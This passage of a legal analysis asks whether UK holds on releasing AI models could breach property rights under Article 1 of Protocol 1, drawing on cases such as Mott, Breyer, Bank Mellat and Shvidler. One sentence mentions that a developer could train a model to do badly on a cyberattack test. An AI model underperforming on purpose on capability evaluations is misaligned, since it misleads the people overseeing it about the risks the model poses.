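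The companies also argued that the rules had deprived them of their goodwill. This failed for lack of evidence, because they had made the claim in general terms, without documents and without saying how much goodwill each company had or which brands it belonged to. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, since it tends to think of its reputation as a single global asset. It would need goodwill figures for the UK and for the particular model.

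### The salmon fisherman who lost 95% of his catch

A restriction can come close to deprivation even when the owner keeps the property. The best British example is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R v Environment Agency* (2018), usually called *Mott*.

Mr Mott had fished for salmon at Lydney in the Severn Estuary since 1975. He used a "putcher rank", an old device made of hundreds of conical baskets that trap salmon returning from the sea. His lease allowed him 650 baskets. He said that the fishery was his full-time job and that he caught about 600 salmon a year, worth about £100 each, or roughly £60,000 before costs.

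He also needed an annual licence from the Environment Agency, which was worried about salmon stocks in the River Wye. On 1 June 2012, the first day of the season, the agency limited him to 30 fish. It set limits of 23 for 2013 and 24 for 2014. At £100 a fish, his income would have dropped from £60,000 to £3,000 in the first year and £2,300 in the second. The agency had based the limit on the lowest catch of any of the estuary's historic fisheries over ten years. Some of those had 50 baskets or fewer, and Mott said their owners fished only as a hobby. The limit ended his business but might have made no difference to those owners.

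The High Court judge found that the case had elements of both deprivation and control. Mott still had his lease and could catch a few fish, but the limits had removed at least 95% of the benefit of his right. The judge considered the limits under the general principle of peaceful enjoyment, without choosing between the two categories, and described them as "closer to deprivation than mere control".

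The UK Supreme Court found no fault with this. Lord Carnwath said that the distinction between taking and control is "neither clear-cut, nor crucial to the analysis". He also noted that nobody had shown the court a case in which a proper environmental control became a taking merely because of its extreme effects on one person. The court focused on how heavily the limits fell on Mott, and held that they breached his rights because the agency had not compensated him. Lord Carnwath stressed that the case was exceptional.

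A developer could use *Mott* to argue that the hold on its model is also "closer to deprivation". But the fishing limits left Mott with 5% of a right that he could use in only one place. For comparison, suppose that a developer expects to earn steady revenue from a model in the UK for 18 months before replacing it, and that the UK provides 5% of the model's worldwide revenue. Suppose also that a hold would not change the replacement's release date.

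| Length of hold | Share of the model's UK revenue lost | Share of its worldwide revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (about 3 months) | 17% | 0.8% |
| One year | 67% | 3.3% |
| 18 months or longer | 100% | 5% |

Even the longest hold costs this developer only a twentieth of what the model earns worldwide. If the court counts only UK earnings, a hold of a little over 17 months takes the loss past the 95% mark. The developer's lawyers would prefer the UK figures in the middle column. *Mott* doesn't settle which column a court should use, because Mr Mott's fishery had no foreign sales.

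### Can a warning or a proposal interfere with property?

A developer may start losing money well before any hold takes effect, because customers may cancel if ministers announce that they intend to stop a certain model. The solar subsidy case, *Breyer*, shows that an announcement can itself be an interference.

The government's barrister, Michael Beloff QC, told the Court of Appeal that a subsidy change that never took effect could not be an interference. He argued that the proposal had not altered anyone's contracts or forbidden anyone to perform them, and that any installers who abandoned their projects had made their own commercial decision. He also warned that governments constantly propose ideas that affect the value of businesses, and that each of them could now lead to a human rights claim.

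The companies relied on three Strasbourg cases about land. The first was *Sporrong and Lönnroth*. In the second, the brewery case from Athens, the city had put up signs on the brewery's land that read "area to be expropriated", and the mayor kept saying that the city would acquire it, but no formal procedure had begun. The European Commission of Human Rights thought this was an interference, but the Strasbourg court did not have to decide the point. In the third, *Matos e Silva v Portugal* (1996), measures for a nature reserve allowed the state to expropriate the owners' land, and for about 13 years they did not know whether it would.

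Lord Dyson accepted that these cases support the general point that a court should look at the practical effect of what the state does, whether or not it changes anyone's legal rights. On the facts both sides had agreed to assume, the solar proposal had made it uneconomic to continue with installations that could not be finished within six weeks. The department knew this was very likely and intended it. The proposal had therefore interfered with the companies' signed contracts.

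Beloff's warning about the consequences did not worry him much. Most proposals do not materially affect anybody's possessions until they lead to a decision, so they are not interferences. Where a proposal does have such an effect, the government can nearly always justify it. The ruling also depended heavily on the assumed facts. *The Court of Appeal on property rights*, a note from 11KBW, the chambers of one of the government's barristers, explains that each company would still have had to prove at trial that the proposal had made its business unviable.

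Suppose that in January a minister publishes a plan to ban the launch of unapproved frontier models from 1 March, and asks developers to plan on that basis. A bank then pulls out of a contract to use a developer's new model from April. Under *Breyer*, the developer could argue that the plan has already interfered with its contract, even if Parliament later rejects the plan. Its argument would be much weaker after a speech like Narayan's in October 2026, which set no date, named no model and left developers to judge whether they could control their own systems.

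A company cannot challenge the committee reports or Sobel's bill in this way, however customers react to them. The Human Rights Act does not count Parliament, or people performing functions in connection with its proceedings, as public authorities.

### When is a hold too short to matter?

Beloff had also relied on duration. The interferences in the Stockholm, Athens and Portuguese cases lasted for years, while the solar companies had faced only a few months of uncertainty. Lord Dyson held that duration affects how serious an interference is and how much the state might have to pay. He accepted that some are too short to count as interferences, but thought duration otherwise makes no difference to whether there is one.

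He did not say how short is too short, and it would be hard to give a number because the answer depends on what happens in that time. Six weeks' notice was short enough to wreck many of the solar companies' projects. A fortnight's delay while AISI completes a test would probably not count if the developer had no fixed launch date and lost no customers, but it might if it made the developer miss a contractual deadline and entitled the customer to leave. Coulson had held in the same case that a claimant must show material economic consequences, although these are not enough on their own.

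### When is a hold so long that it becomes a taking?

The Stockholm case suggests that time alone hardly ever turns a restriction into a taking. The city held an expropriation permit on the Sporrong estate's property for 23 years and one on Mrs Lönnroth's for eight. Construction bans lasted 25 years on the estate's property and 12 on hers. Anyone thinking of buying either property knew that the city might take it at any time.

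The Strasbourg court still held that there had been no deprivation. The right of property had lost some of its substance but had not disappeared, since the owners could still use and sell their buildings. The court classed the building bans as control of use. It considered the permits under the general principle, because they had made ownership "precarious and defeasible", meaning that the owners could lose it whenever the city chose. It found a violation by ten votes to nine, so a long restriction can breach A1P1 without being a taking.

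*Bosphorus v Ireland* is more useful for judging holds on products with a short life. The Turkish airline had leased its aircraft for four years, but could not use it at all for about three of them because the Irish authorities had seized it. The Strasbourg court nevertheless treated the loss as part of a control of use, because the seizure enforced international sanctions against Yugoslavia, whose national airline owned the aircraft. Under a one-year hold, the developer in the example above would lose two thirds of its model's UK sales, a smaller share than the three quarters of the lease that the airline lost, and it could still use the model elsewhere during the hold.

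### Ninety days, one year and no end date

A 90-day hold on a finished model would be a control of use if it is an interference at all. It would clearly be an interference if the developer had signed contracts to supply the model during those 90 days, or if the hold suspended a service with paying customers. Without such contracts or customers, the developer would have to rely on its ownership of the model. The building bans in Stockholm suggest that stopping an owner from using property as it wishes is enough, but the government would reply that copyright has never included a right to sell, and that a three-month delay costs the developer only future income. Whether the weights are a thing the developer owns or just information it is entitled to protect would matter most in this situation.

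A one-year hold would almost certainly interfere with any possession it affects, and the interference would almost certainly be a control of use. The developer could rely more heavily on *Mott* here, particularly if it is a British company with few customers abroad. Models go out of date quickly, so a year's delay may remove most of what the model would have earned. However, the developer would still have the weights at the end and could use them to build its next model, so it would be difficult to say that nothing meaningful was left.

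An indefinite hold is harder to classify. If an Act required approval and the regulator never gave it, a court would probably still call that a control of use, as courts did with the permanent bans on handguns and cattle heads. A series of six-month orders like those in the ControlAI draft is more like the Stockholm permits, because the developer would never know whether the next renewal would be the last, and investors and customers would plan around that uncertainty. A court might well consider the orders together under the general principle and, if they had destroyed nearly all the value of the developer's right, treat them as close to a deprivation.

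To prove a deprivation, the developer would probably need to show that it had no worthwhile use left for the model anywhere. An American company with customers in a hundred other countries could not show this. A British company might be able to if it had built the model solely for the National Health Service and could not adapt it for anyone else, or if the order banned it from running the model at all, including for research.

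## What must the law behind a hold contain?

A hold needs a proper basis in law, whether it controls the use of a model or takes the model away. A hold without one breaches A1P1, however dangerous the model is and however little the delay costs the developer, because courts weigh a measure's public benefit only after finding it lawful.

The Strasbourg court set out this order in *Iatridis v Greece* (1999). Mr Iatridis ran an open-air cinema on land that the Greek state claimed. The authorities evicted him. A Greek court quashed the eviction order, but the finance minister refused to return the cinema. The Strasbourg court found a violation without asking whether the state had a good reason for wanting the site.

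Lord Reed repeated the principle in *AXA General Insurance v Lord Advocate* (2011), in a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in *Breyer*. He called lawfulness the "first and most important requirement" of A1P1 and said that it requires a basis in domestic law that is itself compatible with the rule of law. According to the European Court of Human Rights' property guide, people must be able to find the law and foresee roughly how it will affect them. The law must also protect them against arbitrary decisions and give them a reasonable opportunity to contest a measure.

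### Orders that go beyond the statute

In *Breyer*, the solar companies and the government agreed that a state cannot justify an unlawful interference with possessions. The courts had already ruled that the department had no power to bring the subsidy cut forward, so the two sides argued about whether merely proposing to do so was unlawful.

Sam Grodzinski argued for the companies that ministers cannot lawfully propose something they have no power to do. Otherwise, he said, a department could use a consultation to get a result it could not lawfully get with an order. Michael Beloff replied for the government that the lack of power had not caused the companies' losses. He said they had stopped work because they expected a cut, and would have done the same if the department had proposed to make it through a new Act of Parliament. Grodzinski answered that a court cannot treat an unlawful measure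 as lawful merely because Parliament might have passed a different law.

Mr Justice Coulson had agreed with the companies, but Lord Dyson did not. He said that one purpose of a consultation is to let people point out that a plan is unlawful, so that ministers can change or drop it. He also worried that companies would challenge consultation papers before ministers had decided anything. The proposal was therefore lawful, but the government still had to defend it on fair balance.

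Suppose an AI Act lets the Home Secretary delay a model's release for up to six months, and the Home Secretary orders a nine-month delay. That order is unlawful, even if there is evidence that the model could help someone build a weapon. But only consulting on a nine-month delay is probably lawful, even if the developer loses a customer as a result.

A developer could get the nine-month order quashed in an ordinary judicial review without proving that it had a possession. A1P1 adds a possible claim for damages. It also lets the developer argue that the Act itself is too vague, although a court that agreed could not strike the Act down.

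### How precise must the trigger be?

The Strasbourg court accepts that many laws are vague and that courts and officials work out their meaning over time. It also expects businesses to take legal advice and be careful about the risks of what they do. In a 2024 Ukrainian case about forfeited bail, it accepted a broadly worded provision because the national court had explained thoroughly how it applied. A law can also apply to things people did before it existed, so an Act could cover models that developers had already trained.

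A power can still be too open-ended. In *Gillan and Quinton v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered a law that let police stop and search people in authorised areas without suspicion. A senior officer could authorise an area if it seemed "expedient" for preventing terrorism. The court held that the power had too few limits and safeguards to count as proper law. The case was about privacy, but the court's guide says the same test of lawfulness applies to property.

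A power to delay any model that poses an "unacceptable risk" would have some of the same weaknesses. The phrase leaves unclear what kind of harm matters, how likely it must be, and how a developer could find out before launch whether its model is covered. The power would be open to challenge if the law contained nothing more, but a court would also consider any published guidance, duty to give reasons, time limit and right to go to court.

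UK ministers already have at least one power that they can use on very broad grounds. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them block or undo the purchase of a company because of a "risk to national security", which the Act does not define. LetterOne, an investment group that had to sell its broadband company, asked for a declaration that this power was incompatible with its Convention rights, but did not pursue the point. The High Court therefore assumed in *LetterOne v SSBEIS* (2024) that the Act was compatible, and did not test its wording.

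A defined capability threshold would be much easier to defend. An Act might, for example, allow a hold on any model that completes at least half the tasks in a specified cyberattack test without human help. A developer could then estimate the chance of a hold before promising customers a launch date. However, scores depend on the tools and time that testers allow, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. Publishing the questions would make the test less useful, but the law probably doesn't require that if developers know what the test covers and what score would allow a hold.

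Officials would have to issue any rules that the statute depends on. Romania promised compensation to forest owners who could not use their land because of conservation rules, but more than ten years later it had not published the method for calculating the payments. In 2023 the Strasbourg court found the interference with their property unlawful. A clearance rule would have a similar defect if it banned unapproved models but the regulator never published the tests for approval.

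### Testing the superintelligence bill

The wording on emergency directions in the ControlAI draft falls somewhere between these two kinds. The draft defines the dangerous skills in some detail and requires that the system can use them "independently", with no more than nominal human involvement. A developer can therefore tell which skills matter, but not what level of skill could trigger a direction, because the Home Secretary can act when a system is "approaching" a level that poses a material risk. Ministers can set thresholds that count as evidence that a skill has materially improved, but only for the draft's rules on how developers train their systems.

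A court would probably still accept this power as lawful. The draft sets a time limit and conditions for renewal, and it requires each direction to state its grounds, including the evidence or assessment behind it.

The power to issue suspension notices is easier to challenge, because it depends on the draft's definition of superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage UK security by overcoming or evading the state. The Home Secretary would have to predict what a future system will be able to do and whether today's work will help to build it. The draft names no test or expert body to settle either question.

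The definition of superintelligence may also be broader than intended. Suppose a model cannot carry out a cyberattack by itself but can show a skilled hacker how to evade the intelligence services and do serious damage. Read literally, the draft could treat this model as a superintelligence, because the definition omits the requirement of "independent" skill found elsewhere in the draft. A judge would probably read the definition more narrowly, especially since an individual who deploys such a system could face life in prison, but a developer could not be sure of that when deciding whether to launch.

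### Can officials simply ask a developer to wait?

Ministers and officials don't need a statute to ask a developer to postpone a launch by, say, two months. A developer that agrees because it finds the safety argument convincing has made its own choice.

The position is different if the official adds that the company will lose its government contracts unless it delays the launch. Courts look at the practical effect of what the state does, so the developer could argue that it had no real choice and that the threat interfered with its possessions. If a court agreed, the government would struggle to defend the threat, because ministers cannot compel a company to stop selling a lawful product without legal authority, however dangerous the product is.

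The government would probably cite *Breyer*, where the department's announcement was lawful even though the department intended it to make companies stop work. But Lord Dyson was considering a genuine public consultation, which the companies could answer and which might have changed the department's mind. A private ultimatum gives a developer much less chance to respond. It would be harder for the developer to prove that the request was really a threat, which would take emails or witnesses. A company that works closely with AISI also may not want to sue the government at all.

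### A real chance to challenge the decision

A clear law can still fail if the owner has no effective way to contest how officials apply it. The main authority is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Capital Bank AD v. Bulgaria* (2005). Bulgaria's central bank revoked Capital Bank's licence in November 1997 because it considered the bank insolvent, and less than seven weeks later the bank was in compulsory liquidation. According to a case note, *Capital Bank Ad v Bulgaria*, the Bulgarian courts held that they could not review the central bank's decision. No independent body checked whether the bank was insolvent. The European Court found violations of the right to a fair hearing and A1P1.

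Bulgaria lost again at the European Court of Human Rights in *Korporativna Targovska Banka AD v. Bulgaria* (2022). This time, the people representing the bank depended on the central bank that had withdrawn its licence, so nobody who could challenge the withdrawal had an interest in doing so. The Court found the interference unlawful because the bank had no protection against an arbitrary decision.

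An AI Act could make much the same mistake as the law in *Capital Bank* if it gave AISI's test results too much authority. Suppose the Act says that a model may not launch once AISI certifies that it is dangerous, and that no court may question the certificate. Even if the developer had strong evidence that AISI had made an error, a judge could not consider it.

Under the ControlAI draft, developers could still seek judicial review, but the draft does not expressly require the Home Secretary to hear from them before imposing a hold. The courts can add that duty, as the Supreme Court did for Bank Mellat, although a real emergency might justify hearing the developer afterwards.

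A right to go to court is much less useful if the case takes too long. The government ordered LetterOne to sell its broadband company in December 2022, and the High Court gave judgment 23 months later. At that speed, a developer challenging a six-month hold would get a judgment about 17 months after the hold ended. But courts can move much faster, as they did over the solar proposal.

### What if the evidence is secret?

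A government that holds back a model on security grounds may not want to reveal why. The Justice and Security Act 2013 provides a closed material procedure for this situation. The claimant sees the "open" evidence, but only the judge, the government's side and security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see the "closed" evidence. The special advocates represent the claimant's interests, but once they have seen the closed evidence, they generally need permission to discuss the case with the claimant.

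LetterOne's case shows how much a company may be told. Its founders were Russian, and ministers feared that Russia could use them to gain influence over the broadband company, Upp. Before the order, officials told LetterOne in general terms that the risk came from Upp's ultimate owners and listed the measures they were considering. LetterOne sent three sets of written arguments and met officials twice. It received versions of the government's main assessments only after it went to court.

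Some of these were "gists", or summaries of closed documents, which the government had laid out to look like complete originals. Mr Justice Swift criticised this in February 2024. He also asked for an open statement about the role of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency. According to the statement, two of the Centre's experts had reviewed milder restrictions and concluded that they would not meaningfully reduce the risks. LetterOne asked for the documents behind that conclusion, but the judge decided they were not necessary for a fair hearing.

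LetterOne argued that if the government could safely provide summaries during the case, it could have provided them before making the order. Mrs Justice Farbey rejected this because the duty to consult a company before a decision is narrower than the duty to disclose evidence in later litigation. She found the procedure fair because LetterOne had known enough to respond. The High Court reached its conclusions on the open evidence and said in a separate closed judgment that the secret material supported them. On appeal, which concerned only compensation, the judges did not consider the closed material, according to CaseMine's *L1T FM Holdings Ltd v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*.

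This procedure could work less well for an AI model. If a fault in AISI's testing software makes its result wrong, the developer's engineers may be most likely to notice, but they would not see the closed evidence. The ControlAI draft could cause this problem even before a case reaches court. It lets inspectors test a model without the developer watching, bars the developer from keeping the detailed results, and allows the Home Secretary to disclose only general conclusions. A direction would have to state the evidence for it, but these limits might leave little evidence to include. A developer should at least ask which skill caused concern, roughly how the model performed, and whether AISI could repeat the test with the developer's engineers present.

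### Why this may be a better argument than attacking the policy

A developer that attacks the policy behind a hold has to persuade judges that ministers were wrong about the danger or gave it too much weight. According to its own guide, the European Court of Human Rights reviews a state's view of the public interest only lightly and rarely finds that a measure served no such interest. UK judges are also reluctant to replace a minister's assessment of a security risk with their own.

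Courts are much less deferential about what a statute allows and whether a procedure was fair. Farbey accepted that Parliament had left the assessment of national security risk to ministers, but she decided for herself whether they had treated LetterOne fairly. An argument about lawfulness may also need little technical evidence. For example, a judge can decide that a nine-month hold exceeds a six-month limit without understanding how the model works.

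Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, however, a court must normally refuse a remedy for a procedural mistake if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without it. If a regulator had overwhelming evidence against a model, the developer could prove that the regulator unfairly failed to consult it and still not get the hold lifted.

The government can also correct its mistake and try again. While the solar case was still before the courts, the government introduced a lawful version of the subsidy cut for installations that qualified from 3 March 2012, almost 12 weeks after the date it had originally proposed. Nobody challenged the new version in court. A developer that defeats a badly drafted hold might likewise gain only a few weeks before ministers impose a valid one, though a few weeks of sales are valuable when a model will soon be out of date.

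## How do courts weigh public safety against the cost of delay?

Ministers can have a valid power to hold back a model, use it fairly, and still breach A1P1 if the hold costs the developer too much for the safety it brings. UK courts decide this with a four-stage test, which the Court of Appeal quoted in the school fees case. The judges ask:

1. whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a protected right
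2. whether the measure has a rational connection to that aim
3. whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim
4. whether the harm to the people affected outweighs the importance of the aim, "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement"

Few aims are more important than preventing a biological attack, but under the words quoted in the fourth question, the court counts that aim only to the extent that the hold serves it. If attackers can already get the same help from four other models on sale in the UK, a hold on the fifth achieves very little, and even a modest loss to its developer might outweigh that benefit.

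Lord Reed set out this test in the Bank Mellat case in 2013, drawing on a Canadian judgment from the 1980s. He was in the minority on the result, but vLex's *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, an extract from a later Court of Appeal judgment, confirms that Lord Sumption, who wrote for the majority, did not disagree with the test. The Strasbourg court asks, more loosely, whether the owner has had to bear an "individual and excessive burden".

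### The bank that the Treasury shut out

The Treasury's order of 9 October 2009 cut Bank Mellat off from the UK financial sector because of the bank's alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the order took effect at once and would have lapsed after 28 days without Parliament's approval. The bank lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal.

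The High Court judge had found that Bank Mellat provided banking services to two organisations involved in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. He also found that the bank did not know about their involvement and had conscientiously tried to avoid such customers (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013).

Ministers had told Parliament that there was a problem with Bank Mellat's internal procedures. In court they dropped this explanation and argued that any bank might unwittingly channel money to a weapons programme. The same was true of other Iranian banks, but the Treasury had let them stay in the market, subject to general sanctions and warnings about risky transactions. Lord Sumption found no reason why those measures were enough for the other banks but not for Bank Mellat. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that singling out the bank was irrational and disproportionate.

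The four dissenters thought the Treasury was entitled to a wide margin of judgment and had good reasons for leaving out the other banks. They did not think it was decisive that the government had changed its explanation.

The bank also won on procedure, by six votes to three, because the Treasury had not warned it or given it a chance to respond. The majority relied on the common law duty of fairness, so they did not need to decide whether the Convention required the same. The Treasury had gained nothing by keeping quiet, because the bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily after the order as before it. Governments often justify giving no warning by saying the target would escape the order, and that reason did not apply here. The dissenters on this point said that Parliament had laid down a detailed procedure without a right to be consulted, and that judges should not rewrite it.

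*Bank Mellat* is the leading UK example of a company overturning its exclusion from a market, but the Supreme Court's judgment came three years and eight months after the order.

### How much latitude do ministers get?

The UK Supreme Court returned to the test in July 2025 in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*, a judgment on two appeals about sanctions against Russia. One was about the superyacht *Phi*, which the Transport Secretary had detained in London in March 2022. Its ultimate owner, Mr Naumenko, was a wealthy Russian with no known political role, and he said he was losing substantial income from chartering it. Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, brought the other appeal. The Foreign Secretary had frozen his assets worldwide because of his association with the oligarch Roman Abramovich and his former directorship of a company in Russia's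 extractive industries. The government admitted interfering with the appellants' rights, so the dispute was about whether the interference was justified.

Lord Sales and Lady Rose, who gave the main judgment, said that a court must decide for itself whether a measure is proportionate. A minister does not win merely by considering everything relevant and reaching a reasonable conclusion. However, judges give more weight to the minister's view on questions the minister is better placed to answer.

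On that basis, the UK Supreme Court treated the harm to an owner and the benefit to national security differently. Judges can assess the harm as well as any minister. But the court gave ministers a wide margin in judging the benefit, because they have expert advisers and secret information and answer to the public for their decisions. That margin affected all four stages of the test.

Both appeals failed. The judges accepted that the yacht's charter income would probably reach the Russian economy, and that losing the yacht might make its owner less content with the regime. The government only had to show that detaining one yacht would plausibly add to the combined effect of the sanctions, not that it would change Russian policy. The judges readily found that the detention struck a fair balance, because Mr Naumenko could easily afford the loss.

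Lord Leggatt agreed about the yacht but dissented on Mr Shvidler. He thought the government had failed to show a rational connection between freezing Mr Shvidler's assets and restraining Russia. He also thought judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to ministers on whether the ministers' own decision strikes a fair balance. REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Rules Sanctions Proportionality briefing paper* (2025) quotes him describing the government's case as "so inadequate and lacking in credibility" that it failed. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) compared the dissent to Lord Atkin's lone dissent in *Liversidge v Anderson*, a 1941 wartime case about detention without trial. Later judges accepted Lord Atkin's view.

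Even if that happens again, it may not help an AI developer much. Lord Leggatt was worried about a man who needed the government's permission to spend his own money on food. He did not object to the government stopping a company from earning money with its yacht, and a developer's lost sales are much more like that company's lost earnings.

The developer has one answer to the sanctions cases, which is that sanctions are meant to cause losses. The majority said that the costs of keeping the yacht idle were central to the purpose of detaining it. A safety hold isn't meant to cause losses, so if a milder hold would keep the public just as safe, the government can't justify the extra loss as a way to put pressure on the developer.

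### Late reasons and the limits of deference

The government can strengthen its case after imposing a measure. Mr Shvidler's lawyers complained that the evidence in court went well beyond the reasons the Foreign Secretary had first given. The majority answered that ministers had kept the sanctions under review, so the court should consider the reasons and evidence available by the High Court hearings. The government generally can't rely on reasons it thought of later, though, in an ordinary challenge to how a minister reached a decision.

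A developer therefore shouldn't rely too heavily on weak reasoning in the order, because AISI may have run another month of tests before the hearing. The developer can bring new evidence too. If the developer has fixed the fault that worried AISI, the judge has to decide whether the hold is proportionate for the repaired model.

In the school fees case in February 2026, the Court of Appeal warned judges not to let the idea of a margin replace the four questions. The lower court had asked whether Parliament's choice fell within a "margin of discretion". The appeal judges called margins and levels of scrutiny "helpful tools" but not legal tests. They then worked through the four questions themselves and upheld the tax. Even in foreign policy, where ministers have an "especially broad margin", a judge still has to decide the question. Mondaq reports that the Court of Appeal checked that Saini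 had done this in the Dana Astra case.

The phrase "manifestly without reasonable foundation" has lost some of its importance in the same way. The Strasbourg court uses it when deciding whether a measure serves the public interest. UK courts adopted it as a test in challenges to social and economic policy, and claimants found it very hard to meet. In 2021, in a challenge to the two-child limit on child tax credit, Lord Reed concluded that the phrase did not fully describe the courts' approach and that some cases need much stricter scrutiny. That case was about discrimination, though, and a judge might well apply less strict scrutiny when a company complains only of lost sales.

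How much latitude courts allow for an AI hold will probably depend on the danger and on who assesses it. If the Home Secretary delayed a model because AISI found that it could attack power stations, judges would probably defer almost as much as they did over Russia. They would have less reason to defer if a regulator delayed a model because it rejected too many women's job applications, since courts regularly deal with discrimination and don't need secret intelligence to understand it.

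If the case goes to appeal, the outcome may also depend on how far the appeal judges defer to the first judge. They normally assess proportionality afresh when a case tests a new law that applies generally and has considerable importance for society. If the case is about a one-off decision under settled law, they usually check only whether the first judge went wrong. The first developer to challenge a new AI Act could therefore expect a fresh assessment on appeal, but a later developer might have to accept the High Court's view unless it could show an error.

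### Four months without mussel seed

An AI hold also differs from sanctions because it is meant to find out whether a model is safe, which was not why the yacht was detained. A better comparison for a precautionary pause is O'Sullivan McCarthy, the Irish mussel farm case.

The company had farmed mussels in Castlemaine harbour, County Kerry, since the late 1970s. Each year it fished for young mussels (mussel seed) and moved them to another part of the harbour to grow. EU law protected the harbour's birds and habitats. In December 2007 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had failed to make proper checks before allowing fish and shellfish farming in protected areas.

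On 6 June 2008, three days before the season opened, the Irish minister banned fishing for mussel seed in Castlemaine and 23 other places until the authorities could assess its effects. The company had bought a €1 million boat the month before. The ban in Castlemaine ended on 5 October, 118 days after the season opened, and by then predators had eaten most of the seed. Mussels take two years to grow, so the company had none to sell in 2010. It estimated its lost profit at €289,599.

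The full assessment of the harbour took until April 2011. It was more than 130 pages long and found no reason to expect mussel fishing to disturb the environment.

The company had therefore lost a year's crop while the state investigated a danger that turned out not to be there. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of O’Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development Ltd v. Ireland* (2018), the judges nevertheless found no violation of A1P1. The ban had been temporary and partial. The company could still move and harvest the mussels it already had, its 2008 profits did not suffer, and it fished normally in 2009. The judges were also not convinced that the loss was unavoidable, because the parties disagreed about whether the company could have obtained seed elsewhere. (They counted the lack of compensation as one factor in the balance.)

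The mussel company lost its case even though a short delay can wipe out a much longer period of sales if predators eat the seed before the delay ends. An AI developer could face the same problem if rivals release better models during a hold.

### Nine days from a warning to a ban

The nine British businesses in the cattle-head case had even less time to prepare, and their ban was permanent. On 20 March 1996 the government's scientific advisers reported their latest findings on BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle that people feared might spread to humans. The ban on selling meat from cattle heads took effect nine days later, and six of the nine businesses stopped trading altogether.

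Their accountants valued the businesses at about £8.9 million in total, based on expected earnings. Six of the nine received just over £430,000 between them for unsold stock. They did not dispute the government's aim, but said destroying their livelihoods without compensation was excessive.

In *Pinnacle Meat Processors Company and 8 Others v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a majority of the European Commission of Human Rights rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded. The majority accepted that protecting people from "a potentially fatal disease of unknown proportions" was an aim of the first importance. The owners' ability to reuse or sell their premises and equipment counted against them here too.

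The Commission also thought that the accountants' figures were too high, because fear of BSE must already have seriously depressed the market. The same argument could reduce an AI developer's claim. If AISI publishes evidence that a model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, some customers will avoid it even without a hold. The government could then argue that the danger, not the hold, caused part of the loss.

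### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Neither Ireland nor the UK had to prove that harm would happen. A European scientific committee based its 1994 conclusions on the "theoretical possibility" that BSE could pass to people. In the mussel case, EU law required the minister to look for a "proven absence of risk". In the sanctions appeals, the UK Supreme Court repeated Lord Sumption's earlier remark, from another case, that precautionary decisions rest on "inherently uncertain assessments of the future". So a developer is unlikely to win by arguing that nobody has yet used its model to hurt anyone.

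The developer can argue that the Irish standard came from EU environmental law and should not apply to a UK statute that uses a different test. If an AI Act allows a hold only where a model poses a "material risk", the government has to identify such a risk, and the developer's failure to prove the model safe is not enough. This argument would not work against a clearance rule that expressly requires developers to prove safety before launch.

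The developer should also separate what the government predicts from what it has measured. The government can't test its prediction of how a Russian businessman will react to losing his yacht, but AISI can repeat a cyberattack test. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Sumption called for an "exacting analysis of the factual case" behind a measure. In a later case, he said the court must ask whether the factual basis is robust enough to justify the interference. A developer might show, for example, that AISI tested a version without the safeguards that customers would get, or that a model already on sale scores just as well.

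How much evidence the court requires also depends on what is at stake. The Supreme Court said that a less direct connection may be enough when the public interest is very important. A weak test result might therefore justify a two-month delay over a possible biological weapon, but not the same delay over a chatbot that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

### Does a longer hold need a better reason?

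The length of a hold matters in principle, because a longer hold usually does more harm. But length alone rarely decides the case. The government had kept the yacht in London for three years and four months when it won in the Supreme Court, and the BSE ban had no end date.

Governments have lost cases where a freeze lasted for years without good reason or any way for owners to get relief. This happened with Ukraine's farmland ban and with Stockholm's expropriation permits, where owners could not ask for a shorter permit or claim compensation. A six-month hold with a clear reason and a way to end it early is very different from both.

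A developer's best answer is to measure the hold against the product's commercial life. A 118-day hold would take up more than a fifth of the 18-month sales period in the earlier example. The developer would still need to show lasting harm, because the mussel company had lost a whole crop, yet the Strasbourg court noted that it was earning normal profits again in 2011. Evidence that a large customer signed a three-year contract with a rival during the hold would be much more persuasive than a graph of missed monthly sales.

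Regular reviews help the government if someone actually reviews the evidence. The Irish authorities gave Castlemaine priority and sent the European Commission an interim assessment on 2 October 2008. The minister signed the order lifting the ban the next day. Castlemaine was the only affected coastal site to reopen for seed fishing that year, and the Strasbourg court gave the authorities credit for this.

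A developer could use the same facts against a slower regulator. Suppose AISI finishes testing after eight weeks and finds nothing serious, but the six-month hold stays in force because no review is due. The remaining four months no longer contribute to safety. The developer should send the results to the Home Secretary and ask for an early release. A refusal would make it harder for the government to claim it was keeping the hold under review.

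### Gentler measures, and rivals that stay on sale

At the third stage, a claimant needs to suggest a specific alternative. The sanctions lawyers could not think of one that would have put as much pressure on Russia, and the Supreme Court dealt with the question in a single paragraph. A developer, by contrast, could suggest limiting the model to identified business customers, switching off some of its cyber functions, or giving AISI live access to monitor its use.

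The government would probably argue that these measures are too hard to police, and the school fees case suggests that judges will take that argument seriously. The claimants wanted an exemption for schools with low fees. Officials estimated that a threshold of £7,690 a year would exempt about 250 schools and cost £30 million of the roughly £1.5 billion the tax would raise. The lower court thought this loss relatively modest. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and it gave a great deal of weight to the extra work for officials and the risk that schools would disguise fees as donations.

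A developer should estimate what its alternative to a hold would cost and explain who would check that it works. Ideally, the alternative would need few extra staff at AISI. A developer that wants to publish its model's weights has a much harder task, because it could not recall the weights later.

Exceptions make a strict measure easier to defend. In the yacht case, the government was willing to let the owners move the *Phi* to Southampton for repairs, under suitable security, and they could go to court if it unreasonably refused permission. A hold that lets the developer apply for permission to supply hospitals or safety researchers would similarly be easier to defend. If the Act provides no exceptions, the developer can argue that even a small one would have reduced its losses without much risk.

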